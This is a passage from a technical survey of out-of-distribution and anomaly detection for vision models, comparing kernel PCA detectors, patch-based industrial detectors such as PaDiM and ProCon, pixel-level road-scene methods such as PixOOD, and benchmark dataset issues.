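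### The Cosine-Gaussian kernel

Scaling features to length one does not help if the ID features follow a curve within the remaining directions. Suppose the ID features are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2, with an anomaly at its centre. PCA with one principal direction gives the anomaly a residual of zero and many ID features a larger one, while PCA with two gives every point a residual of zero.

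Kernel PCA first maps the features into another space and then looks for a flat subspace there. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two mapped vectors. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2},$$

which equals one for identical vectors and approaches zero as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls. With $\gamma=0.1$ and four principal directions in the mapped space, every ID feature on the circle has a residual of 0.11, and the anomaly at the centre has one of 0.43.

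Fang and colleagues apply the Gaussian kernel to features scaled to length one and call the combination the Cosine-Gaussian kernel. They took the idea from nearest-neighbour detection, where distances between scaled features separate ID from OOD images well.

The exact map has infinitely many dimensions. Kernel PCA can avoid computing it by working with a matrix of kernel values for all pairs of reference images, but for the ImageNet training set this matrix has about 1.6 trillion entries, or 6.6 terabytes at four bytes each. The detector therefore needs an approximate map of manageable size.

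### Random Fourier features

The 2024 paper uses random Fourier features, which approximate the Gaussian kernel with randomly drawn cosine waves. Its detector is called CoRP because it applies cosine and random Fourier mappings, then PCA.

1. Divide the feature vector by its length to get $x=z/\lVert z\rVert$.
2. Draw $M$ frequency vectors $\omega_i$, whose entries are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\gamma}$, and $M$ phases $u_i$, uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Do this once and keep the values fixed.
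3. Compute the mapped vector
$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\bigl(\cos(\omega_1^\top x+u_1),\dots,\cos(\omega_M^\top x+u_M)\bigr).$$
4. During set-up, compute the mean of the mapped reference features and their $q$ principal directions.
5. For a new image, use the length of the residual in the mapped space as the anomaly score.

The frequencies and phases are random and do not depend on the images. The detector learns only the mean and the principal subspace. A simpler version, CoP, skips steps 2 and 3 and runs PCA on $x$ itself.

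To see why the inner products approximate the kernel, write one term of the product as

$$2\cos(\omega^\top a+u)\cos(\omega^\top b+u)=\cos\bigl(\omega^\top(a-b)\bigr)+\cos\bigl(\omega^\top(a+b)+2u\bigr).$$

The first cosine averages to the kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$, over the normally distributed frequencies, and the second averages to zero over the random phase. With $M$ terms, the standard deviation of the approximation is at most $1/\sqrt{M}$, or 0.016 for the $M=4{,}096$ that Fang and colleagues use on ResNet-50. With this $M$, the map doubles the number of features instead of reducing it.

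### The Nyström map and its landmarks

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the detector with the Nyström map, which builds its coordinates from selected training images. These images, $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M$, are called landmarks. Let $\tilde K$ be the matrix of kernel values between them, with eigenvectors $\tilde U$ and a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues $\tilde\Lambda$. The map is

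$$\phi(x)=\tilde\Lambda^{-1/2}\tilde U^\top\bigl(k(x,\tilde x_1),\dots,k(x,\tilde x_M)\bigr)^\top.$$

The Nyström method describes an image by its similarity to each landmark, then rescales those similarities so that inner products between landmarks exactly equal their kernel values. PCA and the residual calculation proceed as before.

Fang and colleagues use the training images with the lowest energy as landmarks, whereas landmarks are usually chosen to approximate the kernel well everywhere. They define energy as $\ln\sum_k e^{a_k}$ for the classifier's logits $a_k$. With this sign, low energy means that no class has a large logit, so the classifier is unsure.

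The threshold must be high enough to accept most ID images, so it depends on the ID images with the largest residuals. Fang and colleagues expect these residuals near the boundary of the ID data, where random selection leaves gaps because it puts most landmarks in dense regions. They argue that moving landmarks into these gaps should reduce the residuals and allow a lower threshold, which accepts fewer OOD images. They state this as a proposition but do not prove it.

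The argument assumes that low-energy images lie at the outer boundary of the ID features, but some may lie between two known classes, or be mislabelled or badly cropped. The argument also assumes that the residuals of OOD images stay large when the landmarks move closer to them, and that the residuals of ordinary ID images do not grow when landmarks leave the dense regions.

Detection also relies on images in the gaps between landmarks having large residuals, which may not hold. The Nyström map keeps only the part of the exact mapped vector that the landmarks can represent, and the detector's score omits the rest. If the kernel is narrow, an image far from every landmark has kernel values near zero and maps close to the origin, where its residual may be large or small.

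Low-energy landmarks nevertheless performed best in the experiments. On the standard ResNet-50, they gave an average AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.2% for randomly chosen landmarks and 83.8% for high-energy ones. Random landmarks did about as well as random Fourier features (87.5%), so the advantage of the Nyström version seems to come from choosing landmarks by energy rather than from using training images, possibly because the energy adds information from the classifier's logits, which the detector does not otherwise use. Compared with random landmarks, low-energy ones raised AUROC from 84.6% to 90.2% on the SUN scenes but left it at 97.4% on textures.

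### Results on ImageNet-1K

Both papers use the same four OOD sets as Shen and colleagues (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). Some images in these sets show objects from ImageNet classes. The table gives the average AUROC and FPR95 in percent. In the middle column, the ResNet-50 was trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned.

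| Detector | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, contrastive | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA residual | 57.5 / 84.4 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.0 / 54.0 | 90.9 / 38.5 | 86.7 / 56.8 |
| Energy score | 86.2 / 58.4 | 90.4 / 40.3 | 87.9 / 41.0 |
| CoP | 83.9 / 58.4 | 92.2 / 35.5 | – |
| CoRP | 87.5 / 48.6 | 92.9 / 32.1 | 87.3 / 51.3 |
| Nyström version | 91.0 / 38.2 | 94.9 / 20.1 | 88.9 / 41.9 |

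On the standard ResNet-50, scaling the features to length one added 26.4 points to the AUROC of plain PCA, and the random Gaussian map added another 3.7. Feature length was therefore a much bigger problem than curvature. The Gaussian map mattered more in relative terms on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-18, where it raised the score from 91.2% with CoP to 95.0% with CoRP, compared with 94.2% for a nearest-neighbour search.

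Other kernels did not bring the same improvement. With random maps on scaled features, a Laplacian kernel reached 80.6% and a polynomial kernel 78.0%, both below CoP. A Gaussian kernel with random Fourier features but without scaling was no better than chance, at 50.6%. Fang and colleagues report an AUROC of 35.4% and an FPR95 of 38.2% for the unscaled Gaussian kernel with the Nyström map, but these figures cannot both be right. An FPR95 of 38.2% means about 62% of OOD images score higher than 95% of ID images, so the AUROC must be at least 58%.

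The averages also combine very different results from individual OOD sets. At the usual threshold, CoRP on the standard ResNet-50 accepted 9.0% of the textures but 72.8% of the images from Places. The Nyström version reduced the Places figure to 57.4%.

On the vision transformer, both kernel detectors beat the nearest-neighbour search but not every competitor. Mahalanobis++ and NNGuide, which combines a nearest-neighbour search with the energy score, both reached an AUROC of 91.3%. The combination of CoRP with the Nyström version had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison, at 32.2%, but an AUROC of only 88.6%.

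The kernel's advantage shrinks when the residual is combined with a score from the logits, as in many practical detectors. ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before computing the logits, reached 93.0% on the standard ResNet-50. Multiplying its score by a term based on an ordinary PCA residual, divided by feature length, raised this to 95.8%. Using CoRP instead of that residual gave 96.0%, and using the Nyström version gave 96.8%. On the smaller MobileNetV2, these three combinations reached 91.7%, 92.3% and 94.8%. A linear residual that corrects for length is thus a strong alternative to random Fourier features when the detector also uses the logits.

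*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, an independent benchmark, compared 22 scores on four small and medium-sized ID datasets and tuned their settings on ID data only. With fine-tuned vision transformers, kernel PCA was in the top group on three of the four ID datasets for OOD images of intermediate difficulty, but other scores performed best on convolutional networks.

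Like other feature-based detectors, kernel PCA is worse than softmax confidence at detecting ordinary classification errors. Shin and Kim report an AUROC of 68% to 75% on this task. They fitted the subspace to features of correctly classified images, but the features of a misclassified image from a known class can still lie close to that subspace.

### Time and storage

The next table gives the resources needed to score one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, not counting the backbone. The figures for CoP come from the 2024 paper and the others from the extension.

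| Detector | What it stores | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | All 1,281,167 training feature vectors | 20 GiB | 15.59 ms |
| CoP | Mean and principal directions | 22 MiB | 0.035 ms |
| CoRP | 4,096 frequency vectors and phases, mean and principal directions | 93 MiB | 0.464 ms |
| Nyström version | 2,048 landmarks, eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their kernel matrix, mean and principal directions | 83 MiB | 0.212 ms |

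The 2024 paper gives only 29 MiB and 0.086 milliseconds for CoRP, but its storage figure covers just the mean and principal directions. The missing 64 MiB is exactly the size of 4,096 frequency vectors with 2,048 entries each, at eight bytes per number. Neither paper explains the difference in time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the time and memory that the nearest-neighbour search needs. Storing its vectors at four bytes per number would take about 10 GiB. Searching a random subset of the training images would save time and memory, but Fang and colleagues tested only the full set. The kernel detectors would still be far smaller unless the subset contained less than about 1% of the images.

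Fang and colleagues describe the computation in CoRP as proportional to $M$, but each of the $M$ cosines requires an inner product with the whole feature vector. For ResNet-50, these inner products take about 8.4 million multiplications before the projection onto the subspace, which is still small compared with the roughly four billion in the backbone.

### Choosing the kernel width and subspace size

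The squared distance between two feature vectors of length one is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A similar pair with a cosine of 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.2, and a pair at right angles has a squared distance of 2. The table shows their kernel values for three settings of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Similar pair | Pair at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
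| 1 | 0.819 | 0.135 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

At $\gamma=50$, even similar images are nearly orthogonal in the mapped space, so PCA finds no useful common directions. At $\gamma=0.01$, the kernel is nearly linear over the distances in the data, and the detector ranks images much as PCA on the scaled features would. Detection was best between these extremes, and the Nyström version was much more sensitive to $\gamma$ than CoRP.

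The two maps also need subspaces of different sizes. The Nyström version worked best when the principal directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the mapped space, while CoRP did better with a moderate share. Fang and colleagues suggest that random features concentrate the useful information in fewer directions, but do not test this. CoP worked well with about 90% of the variance explained.

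Both versions improved with more random features or landmarks. The Nyström version with 1,024 low-energy landmarks still beat CoRP with 4,096 random features, so good landmarks can save memory as well as improve accuracy. The choice of layer also mattered, as CoRP's AUROC fell from 87.5% to 67.4% when it used features from the first of ResNet-50's four main blocks instead of the last.

These settings are hard to tune without OOD images. The extension reports sensitivity on the same four OOD sets as its main results and describes no separate tuning data. Its best figures may therefore be slightly optimistic, especially for the Nyström version, which depends more on an accurate $\gamma$.

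### Learning the kernel from ID data

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for tuning is a limitation, and in the extension they test ways to learn the kernel from labelled ID images. One method selects and weights random features so that images of the same class have similar mapped vectors. Another learns the Gaussian kernel's parameters by training a Gaussian process, a probabilistic kernel model, to classify the ID images. For comparison, they train a small autoencoder to reconstruct the feature vectors.

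| Detector | Mapped dimensions | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRP, tuned by hand | 4,096 | 87.5 | 48.6 |
| Selected random features | 1,961 | 87.9 | 46.6 |
| Random features, learned kernel | 2,048 | 89.8 | 42.4 |
| Nyström, tuned by hand | 2,048 | 91.0 | 38.2 |
| Nyström, learned kernel | 2,048 | 92.5 | 32.3 |
| Feature autoencoder | 2,048 | 82.8 | 60.2 |

The learned kernels did better than the hand-tuned ones, and random features needed only half as many dimensions. The learned kernels could reduce the dependence on OOD data for tuning because their training objectives use only ID images and labels, but the number of principal directions still has to be chosen. The autoencoder is also nonlinear but did worst, probably because it shares the weakness of image autoencoders described earlier.

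## Detecting small unknown objects inside a familiar scene

Kernel and subspace detectors usually represent a whole image with one feature vector. In ResNet-50 and many other backbones, this vector is an average over all positions in the image, and averaging can hide a small unknown object. Suppose a network averages the features of 14 × 14 = 196 image patches. If one patch deviates by 10 units from its normal value and the others stay the same, the average moves by 10/196, or about 0.05 units.

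A detector can reliably detect a 0.05-unit shift in the average only if the average varies little between normal images. If each of the 196 patches varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√196 ≈ 0.07. The object then shifts its own patch by 10 standard deviations but the average by only 0.7. In practice, patches often vary together, for example with the lighting, which makes the average vary more and the object even harder to detect from it.

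*Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* proves a general version of this result for detectors that average features over neighbouring slices of a scan. Let $\alpha$ be the share of slices that the anomaly affects, $\Delta$ a lower bound on their average displacement, and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference in any other slice. The average then moves by at least $\alpha\Delta-(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=1/196$ and $\Delta=10$, this bound reaches zero at $\varepsilon\approx0.05$, so differences that small in the other slices could cancel the anomaly's effect.

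### The cost of scoring each location

A detector can avoid this dilution by scoring each patch, pixel or detected object separately, but it needs more comparisons and more memory. Suppose the reference set has 200 images with 784 patches each, and each patch has 768 features. A nearest-neighbour detector that scores whole images stores 200 vectors (0.6 megabytes) and computes 200 distances per test image. One that scores patches stores 156,800 vectors (482 megabytes) and computes about 123 million distances per test image, because it compares each of the 784 test patches with every stored patch.

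*PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by storing only a mean and a covariance matrix for each location. PRISM-V later combined this design with random filters. PaDiM joins the features from three layers of a pretrained network, which gives 448 features per location with a ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis distances at all locations form an anomaly map, and the largest distance is the image's score. The time per image does not depend on the size of the reference set.

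Full covariance matrices for 448 features on a 56 × 56 grid still take 2.5 gigabytes of memory, so Defard and colleagues tested two ways to shorten the vectors, keeping either a random selection of the features or the leading PCA components. The table gives their results on the industrial benchmark MVTec AD. The pixel AUROC measures how well the map ranks defective pixels above normal ones, so large defects count more. The per-region overlap (PRO) measures how much of each defect the map covers, giving every defect equal weight and averaging over false positive rates from 0 to 30%.

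| Features per location | Pixel AUROC (%) | PRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 448 | 97.1 | 90.8 |
| 200, chosen at random | 97.0 | 90.5 |
| 200 PCA components | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| 100, chosen at random | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| 100 PCA components | 93.5 | 85.7 |

With 100 random features, the matrices took 125 megabytes, and the AUROC fell by only 0.4 points. The results hardly varied across ten random selections. PCA did worse because it keeps the directions in which normal patches vary most, and defects may appear in other directions.

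The PaDiM experiment randomly selected 100 of 448 features and dropped the rest. A random projection would mix all 448, so the experiment does not show that random projection beats PCA. Zhao and colleagues found that random selection did worse than random projection on MNIST. PaDiM's features are probably redundant enough for selection to work.

Like PRISM-V, PaDiM needs aligned images, which suits a fixed camera above a production line but not a camera on a moving car.

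### PatchCore and SubspaceAD

PatchCore (Roth et al., 2022) compares patches regardless of their location. It stores a representative subset of the normal patch features, called a coreset, and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored feature (Chae, Luo et al., *ProCon*, 2026).

A common way to build a coreset is to start with one patch and repeatedly add the patch farthest from those already chosen. If the patch features are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the first choice is 0, the next choices are 10 and then 3. This method keeps rare but normal patches that a random subset might miss. However, it also tends to keep a defective patch that entered the reference set by mistake, and similar defects then get low scores.

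In the example with 156,800 patches, a 5% coreset has 7,840 vectors and reduces the distances computed per image from 123 million to 6.1 million.

SubspaceAD replaces the stored patches with a single principal subspace. It applies PCA to the patch features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and scores each patch by its feature residual. The size of the subspace doesn't depend on the number of reference images. With 1,536 features and 500 directions, for example, it takes about 3 megabytes. Scoring a patch takes one matrix product instead of a search. The stored statistics are compact, but the backbone that SubspaceAD used in Yi and colleagues' comparison was very large.

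The single subspace has to cover every kind of normal patch, so an anomaly whose features fall between those of two normal groups can lie inside it and have no residual. A nearest-neighbour search might detect that anomaly. Neither method uses location, so both can miss a normal part in the wrong place unless the backbone's features also reflect the part's surroundings.

### ProCon

ProCon combines a fixed random projection with several patch memories.

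1. Resize the image to 392 × 392 pixels and extract features for 28 × 28 = 784 patches from four layers of DINOv2. Scale each vector to length one.
2. Multiply it by a fixed random matrix that reduces 768 features to 512. Each layer has its own matrix.
3. For each layer, build five coresets with different random seeds. To save time, the selection uses distances in only 192 dimensions, but the memories store all 512.
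4. For each test patch $z$, find its five nearest neighbours $m_j$ in a memory and compute their weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{-\lVert z-m_j\rVert^2/\tau}$. The distance from $z$ to this average is the patch's score. The constant $\tau$ is the median squared distance between the image's patches and their neighbours.
5. Take the median score over the five memories, then the mean over the four layers.

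The weighted average is meant to detect a defective patch that resembles one stored patch. Suppose the features are single numbers, the test patch is at 0, and its neighbours are at 0.2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The nearest-neighbour distance is only 0.2, but with $\tau=4$ the weighted average is 1.28, so ProCon gives the patch a score of 1.28. But averaging can also hide an anomaly. If the neighbours lie at equal distances on both sides of the test patch, with equal total weight on each side, the score is zero even when all of them are far away.

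Chae and colleagues call the weighted average a "soft projection", which is unrelated to the random matrix. Their ablation adds one component at a time, using 1% coresets. Pixel average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are defective and recall is the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. All entries are percentages.

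| Version | MVTec AD, image AUROC | MVTec AD, pixel AP | VisA, image AUROC | VisA, pixel AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, one memory | 99.5 | 67.4 | 97.8 | 47.3 |
| Adds five memories | 99.7 | 68.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| Adds the soft projection | 99.7 | 69.6 | 98.5 | 50.3 |
| Adds separate memories for four layers | 99.7 | 73.0 | 99.1 | 52.3 |

The soft projection improved pixel AP by 1.1 points on MVTec AD and 2.3 on VisA. Every version in the ablation uses the random matrix, so its results do not show whether the matrix affects accuracy. The projection reduces memory use by only a third.

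PatchCore's published pixel AP on MVTec AD is 56.1%, while the plain nearest-neighbour version here reaches 67.4%. Most of ProCon's advantage over PatchCore therefore probably comes from its newer backbone. Chae and colleagues also chose the layers using results on MVTec AD and VisA, which may slightly inflate those figures. On Real-IAD, a larger industrial benchmark, they kept the same layers and scoring rule and reported an image AUROC of 93.2%, compared with 89.4% for PatchCore.

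ProCon searches 20 memories for every image. With 5% coresets, this takes as many distance calculations as one search through all the original patches of a single layer. In the example with 200 reference images, the memories take up 321 megabytes. Using one memory per layer instead of five would reduce the distance calculations and storage by 80%. In Chae and colleagues' test with 1% coresets, this change lowered pixel AP by only 0.2 points.

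### Benchmarks for road scenes

A street scene contains many kinds of normal objects, in positions that vary between images. The benchmarks Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a detector can find the pixels of unknown objects in such scenes. The detectors usually learn from Cityscapes, a dataset of street images with each pixel labeled as one of 19 classes, such as road, car and person. Part of Fishyscapes uses images of small objects lying on the road, taken from the Lost and Found dataset. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an anomaly track, with unknown objects anywhere in the scene, an obstacle track limited to the road, and a third track based on Lost and Found.

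Both benchmarks report pixel AP and a false positive rate. They treat anomalous pixels as positive, so the false positive rate is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous pixels. This is the reverse of the FPR95 defined at the start. SegmentMeIfYouCan also reports a mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall for whole connected regions and is averaged over several thresholds.

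A low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. A 2,048 × 1,024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, and a small object might cover 2,000 of them. If a detector flags 1,900 of the object's pixels at a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 21,000 normal pixels, so its precision is only 8%. Average precision reflects this imbalance, but AUROC largely does not.

### PixOOD

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) builds a pixel-level detector from a frozen DINOv2 backbone without using outlier images. For each class, the method selects up to 1,000 representative vectors that cover the training patches. A small network learns to classify each patch. The detector describes a new patch by its largest class logit and its distance to the nearest representative.

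PixOOD fits a normal distribution to these pairs of numbers on the training data and assumes a much broader one for unknown objects. The ratio of the two densities measures how typical a patch is. The method converts this ratio into a score between 0 and 1, so that a threshold of 0.95, for example, accepts about 95% of normal training patches.

Using several representatives per class helps because patches of the same class can look very different, such as the wheels and windscreen of a car. On three road datasets, a single mean vector per class gave an average AP of 88.1%, compared with 94.1% for 200 representatives and 94.8% for 1,000. Distance to the nearest representative alone gave 81.1% and softmax confidence alone gave 73.9%, so combining the two signals improves detection considerably.

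The next table compares PixOOD with UNO, a 2024 method that trains a segmentation network with an extra class for outliers. One version of UNO uses real outlier images and the other uses synthetic ones. The "road" version of PixOOD treats only road and pavement as normal, while the "unified" version treats all 19 classes as normal. The entries are AP and false positive rate in percent.

| Method | Fishyscapes, road only | Fishyscapes, whole image | Obstacle track | Anomaly track |
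|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road | 93.6 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 59.4 | 88.9 / 0.3 | – |
| PixOOD, unified | 81.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 82.6 / 0.5 | 86.0 / 25.0 |
| UNO, synthetic outliers | 89.4 / 1.5 | 74.8 / 6.8 | 89.0 / 0.6 | 96.1 / 2.3 |
| UNO, real outliers | 93.6 / 0.7 | 81.9 / 1.3 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 96.3 / 2.0 |

On the road surface, PixOOD performed as well on Fishyscapes as the version of UNO trained with real outliers, but it had a lower AP on the obstacle track. In Vojíř and colleagues' comparison, the highest AP on Fishyscapes was 94.5% for the road only (Mask2Anomaly) and 82.7% for the whole image (EAM). The highest AP was 95.1% on the obstacle track (RbA) and 96.3% on the anomaly track (UNO). All four methods were trained with outlier images.

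PixOOD has more trouble marking whole regions than scoring individual pixels. On the obstacle track, the road version had a mean F1 of 50.8%, compared with 76.3% for UNO with synthetic outliers, although their AP was almost equal. PixOOD scores patches without using information about object shape, so it often leaves holes in objects or marks too large an area.

PixOOD's advantage appeared when Vojíř and colleagues took detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested them on different scenes, still images of Indian roads. Within the road area, PixOOD had an average precision of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 5.1%, compared with 76.1% and 68.9% for RbA with outlier training, and 66.3% and 90.8% for UNO.

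PixOOD needs little storage but a lot of computation. The representatives take at most about 78 megabytes, and the small classifier adds little. Setting up the detector took about 35 hours on one graphics card for roughly 2,500 images. Scoring an image of about 2,000 × 1,000 pixels takes 4.7 seconds because PixOOD first enlarges the feature map sevenfold in each direction. Without enlargement, scoring takes 1.2 seconds, but the average AP in the ablation falls from 94.8% to 92.1%. Both versions are too slow to check every frame from a car's camera. The comparison does not include running times for the other methods, so readers cannot tell from it which detector is fastest at a given accuracy.

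### SAFE

An object detector already draws a box around each object it recognises, so a monitor can score a few boxes instead of thousands of patches. *SAFE*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, uses this approach to add a monitor without retraining the detector. Several of the same researchers also developed Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion.

SAFE takes its features from shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past several layers. It uses only shortcuts that contain a convolution followed by batch normalization, and ResNet-50 has four of these. Shortcuts help preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalization scales features using the mean and variance of the training data, so unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually large values. SAFE pools the features inside each predicted box and joins the results into one vector, which has 3,840 entries for ResNet-50.

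A small three-layer network turns this vector into an OOD score. To train it without real OOD objects, Wilson and colleagues alter each training image $x$ by the fast gradient sign method:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the object detector's training loss and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the change. The small network learns to distinguish objects in the original images from the same objects in the altered ones. Training takes five passes over the data and requires gradients, but scoring a new image only requires running the object detector as usual and the small network.

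The main comparison is with VOS, which retrains the object detector using artificial outliers. The ID datasets are PASCAL VOC, which contains photographs of common objects, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The OOD sets are OpenImages and MS-COCO, with classes that appear in the ID data removed. The table lists AUROC and FPR95 in percent for a RegNetX backbone, and FPR95 again treats known objects as positive.

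| ID data | OOD data | VOS | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 87.6 / 48.3 | 94.4 / 17.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO | 89.0 / 47.8 | 87.0 / 36.3 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 92.1 / 27.2 | 96.0 / 14.0 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 89.1 / 36.6 | 93.9 / 21.7 |

The fall in FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7% is the largest of the four. With PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, SAFE had a lower FPR95 than VOS but also a lower AUROC. The AUROC gap was wider with a ResNet-50 (80.3% for SAFE and 88.7% for VOS), while the FPR95 values were almost equal.

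The result depends largely on the choice of layers. With a ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC as ID data and OpenImages as OOD data, the four chosen layers gave an FPR95 of 20.1%, compared with 77.9% for four other layers picked at random and 26.7% for a set of 60 layers. In the same setting, existing detectors that need no retraining did much worse than the four chosen layers, with 55.7% for a nearest-neighbour distance and 96.3% for the Mahalanobis distance.

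An alteration strength $\epsilon$ between about 4 and 8 worked well on ResNet-50, but Wilson and colleagues used 1 on RegNetX. A designer with a new backbone may therefore have to tune $\epsilon$ without OOD examples.

SAFE can score only objects that the detector has found, so it misses an unfamiliar obstacle if the detector draws no box around it. PixOOD does not have this limitation because it scores every part of the image.

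### From local scores to one alarm

A system that must decide whether to trust a whole image has to combine the local scores into one. Taking the maximum, as PaDiM does, preserves the signal from a single unusual patch. However, every additional location gives a normal image another chance to produce a high score. If each of $m$ locations independently has a false-alarm probability $p$, the probability of at least one false alarm in the image is

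$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

The table shows this probability for $p=0.1\%$. The last column gives the threshold, in standard deviations above the mean, that limits false alarms to 5% of normal images if scores are normally distributed.

| Locations | Images with a false alarm at $p=0.1\%$ | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| 196 | 17.8% | 3.5 |
| 784 | 54.4% | 3.8 |
| 3,136 | 95.7% | 4.2 |

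Neighbouring locations usually have correlated scores, so the real false-alarm rate is often lower than the independence assumption predicts. Designers can avoid this assumption by computing the maximum score for each image in a separate set of in-distribution images and choosing a threshold that 95% of these maxima stay below. They must repeat this whenever the image resolution or the number of locations changes.

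With the threshold of 3.5 for 196 locations, an object at 10 standard deviations is still easy to detect, but one at 3 is usually missed. The maximum patch score is also poor at detecting weak changes across the whole image. If fog raises all 196 patch scores by half a standard deviation, their average rises by 7 of its own standard deviations, but the maximum exceeds the threshold in only about a quarter of images. A monitor therefore needs both a global and a local score to detect both fog and small objects.

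ProCon compromises between the average and the maximum by scoring an image as the mean of its highest 0.5% of patch scores, which is about four of 784 patches. This reduces the influence of a single accidental high score, but also that of an object that covers only one patch. If that patch scores 10 and the next three score 3, the image score is 4.75, whereas the maximum would give 10.

*Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* provides evidence of a trade-off between finding small lesions and avoiding false positives in brain scans of stroke patients and healthy people. The coarse version of its CS3F method averages features over blocks of 14 slices, and the fine version uses blocks of 2. At a threshold that accepted 99% of normal voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), the fine version found 34.6% of the small lesions, compared with 11.5% for the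 coarse version, but it also raised the number of false-positive regions per scan from 2.7 to 11.9. When each scan was scored by its maximum voxel score, the AUROC for separating patients from healthy people was 88.2% with the coarse version and 84.8% with the fine one. Averaging the coarse and fine maps before taking the maximum raised the AUROC to 88.6%, but the combined map found only 15.4% of the small lesions.

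## What image-level benchmarks measure

To test a detector on whole images, researchers train a classifier on one public dataset and use images from other datasets as OOD. The detector scores the ID test images and the OOD images, and the researchers report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset, usually with an average over them. That average depends heavily on which OOD datasets they choose.

Many papers use one of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other as near-OOD data. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, so they differ in content but hardly in appearance. House numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenes serve as far-OOD data, which differ from CIFAR in both respects. The common test for ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, uses the same four OOD sets as the kernel experiments: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

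*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Its benchmark standardizes this choice for four in-distribution (ID) datasets.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
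| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into near and far by their content. For ImageNet, they sorted the sets by how poorly detectors did on them, so the lower scores on the near-OOD sets partly follow from the definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* instead measures the distance between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. By that measure, images of house numbers are at an intermediate distance from CIFAR but far from TinyImageNet.

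OpenOOD v1.5 also includes three sets of covariate-shifted images, which show ImageNet classes under changed conditions. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-R shows the objects in other styles, such as drawings, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

*In or Out?* counts an image as OOD for ImageNet-1K only if it shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. It reports a manual check of 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets, leaving out unclear cases. Some images were not OOD under this definition because their category overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. Others happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures.

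The table gives the share of such images. The last two columns give the AUROC and FPR95 of an ideal detector, which scores images with known objects like ordinary ID images and scores every other image higher. If the share is $c$, the AUROC is $1-c/2$ and the FPR95 is $0.95c$. All entries are percentages.

| OOD set | Images with known objects | Ideal AUROC | Ideal FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
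| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 39.5 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 87.2 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 89.9 | 19.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 | 4.7 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 98.8 | 2.4 |

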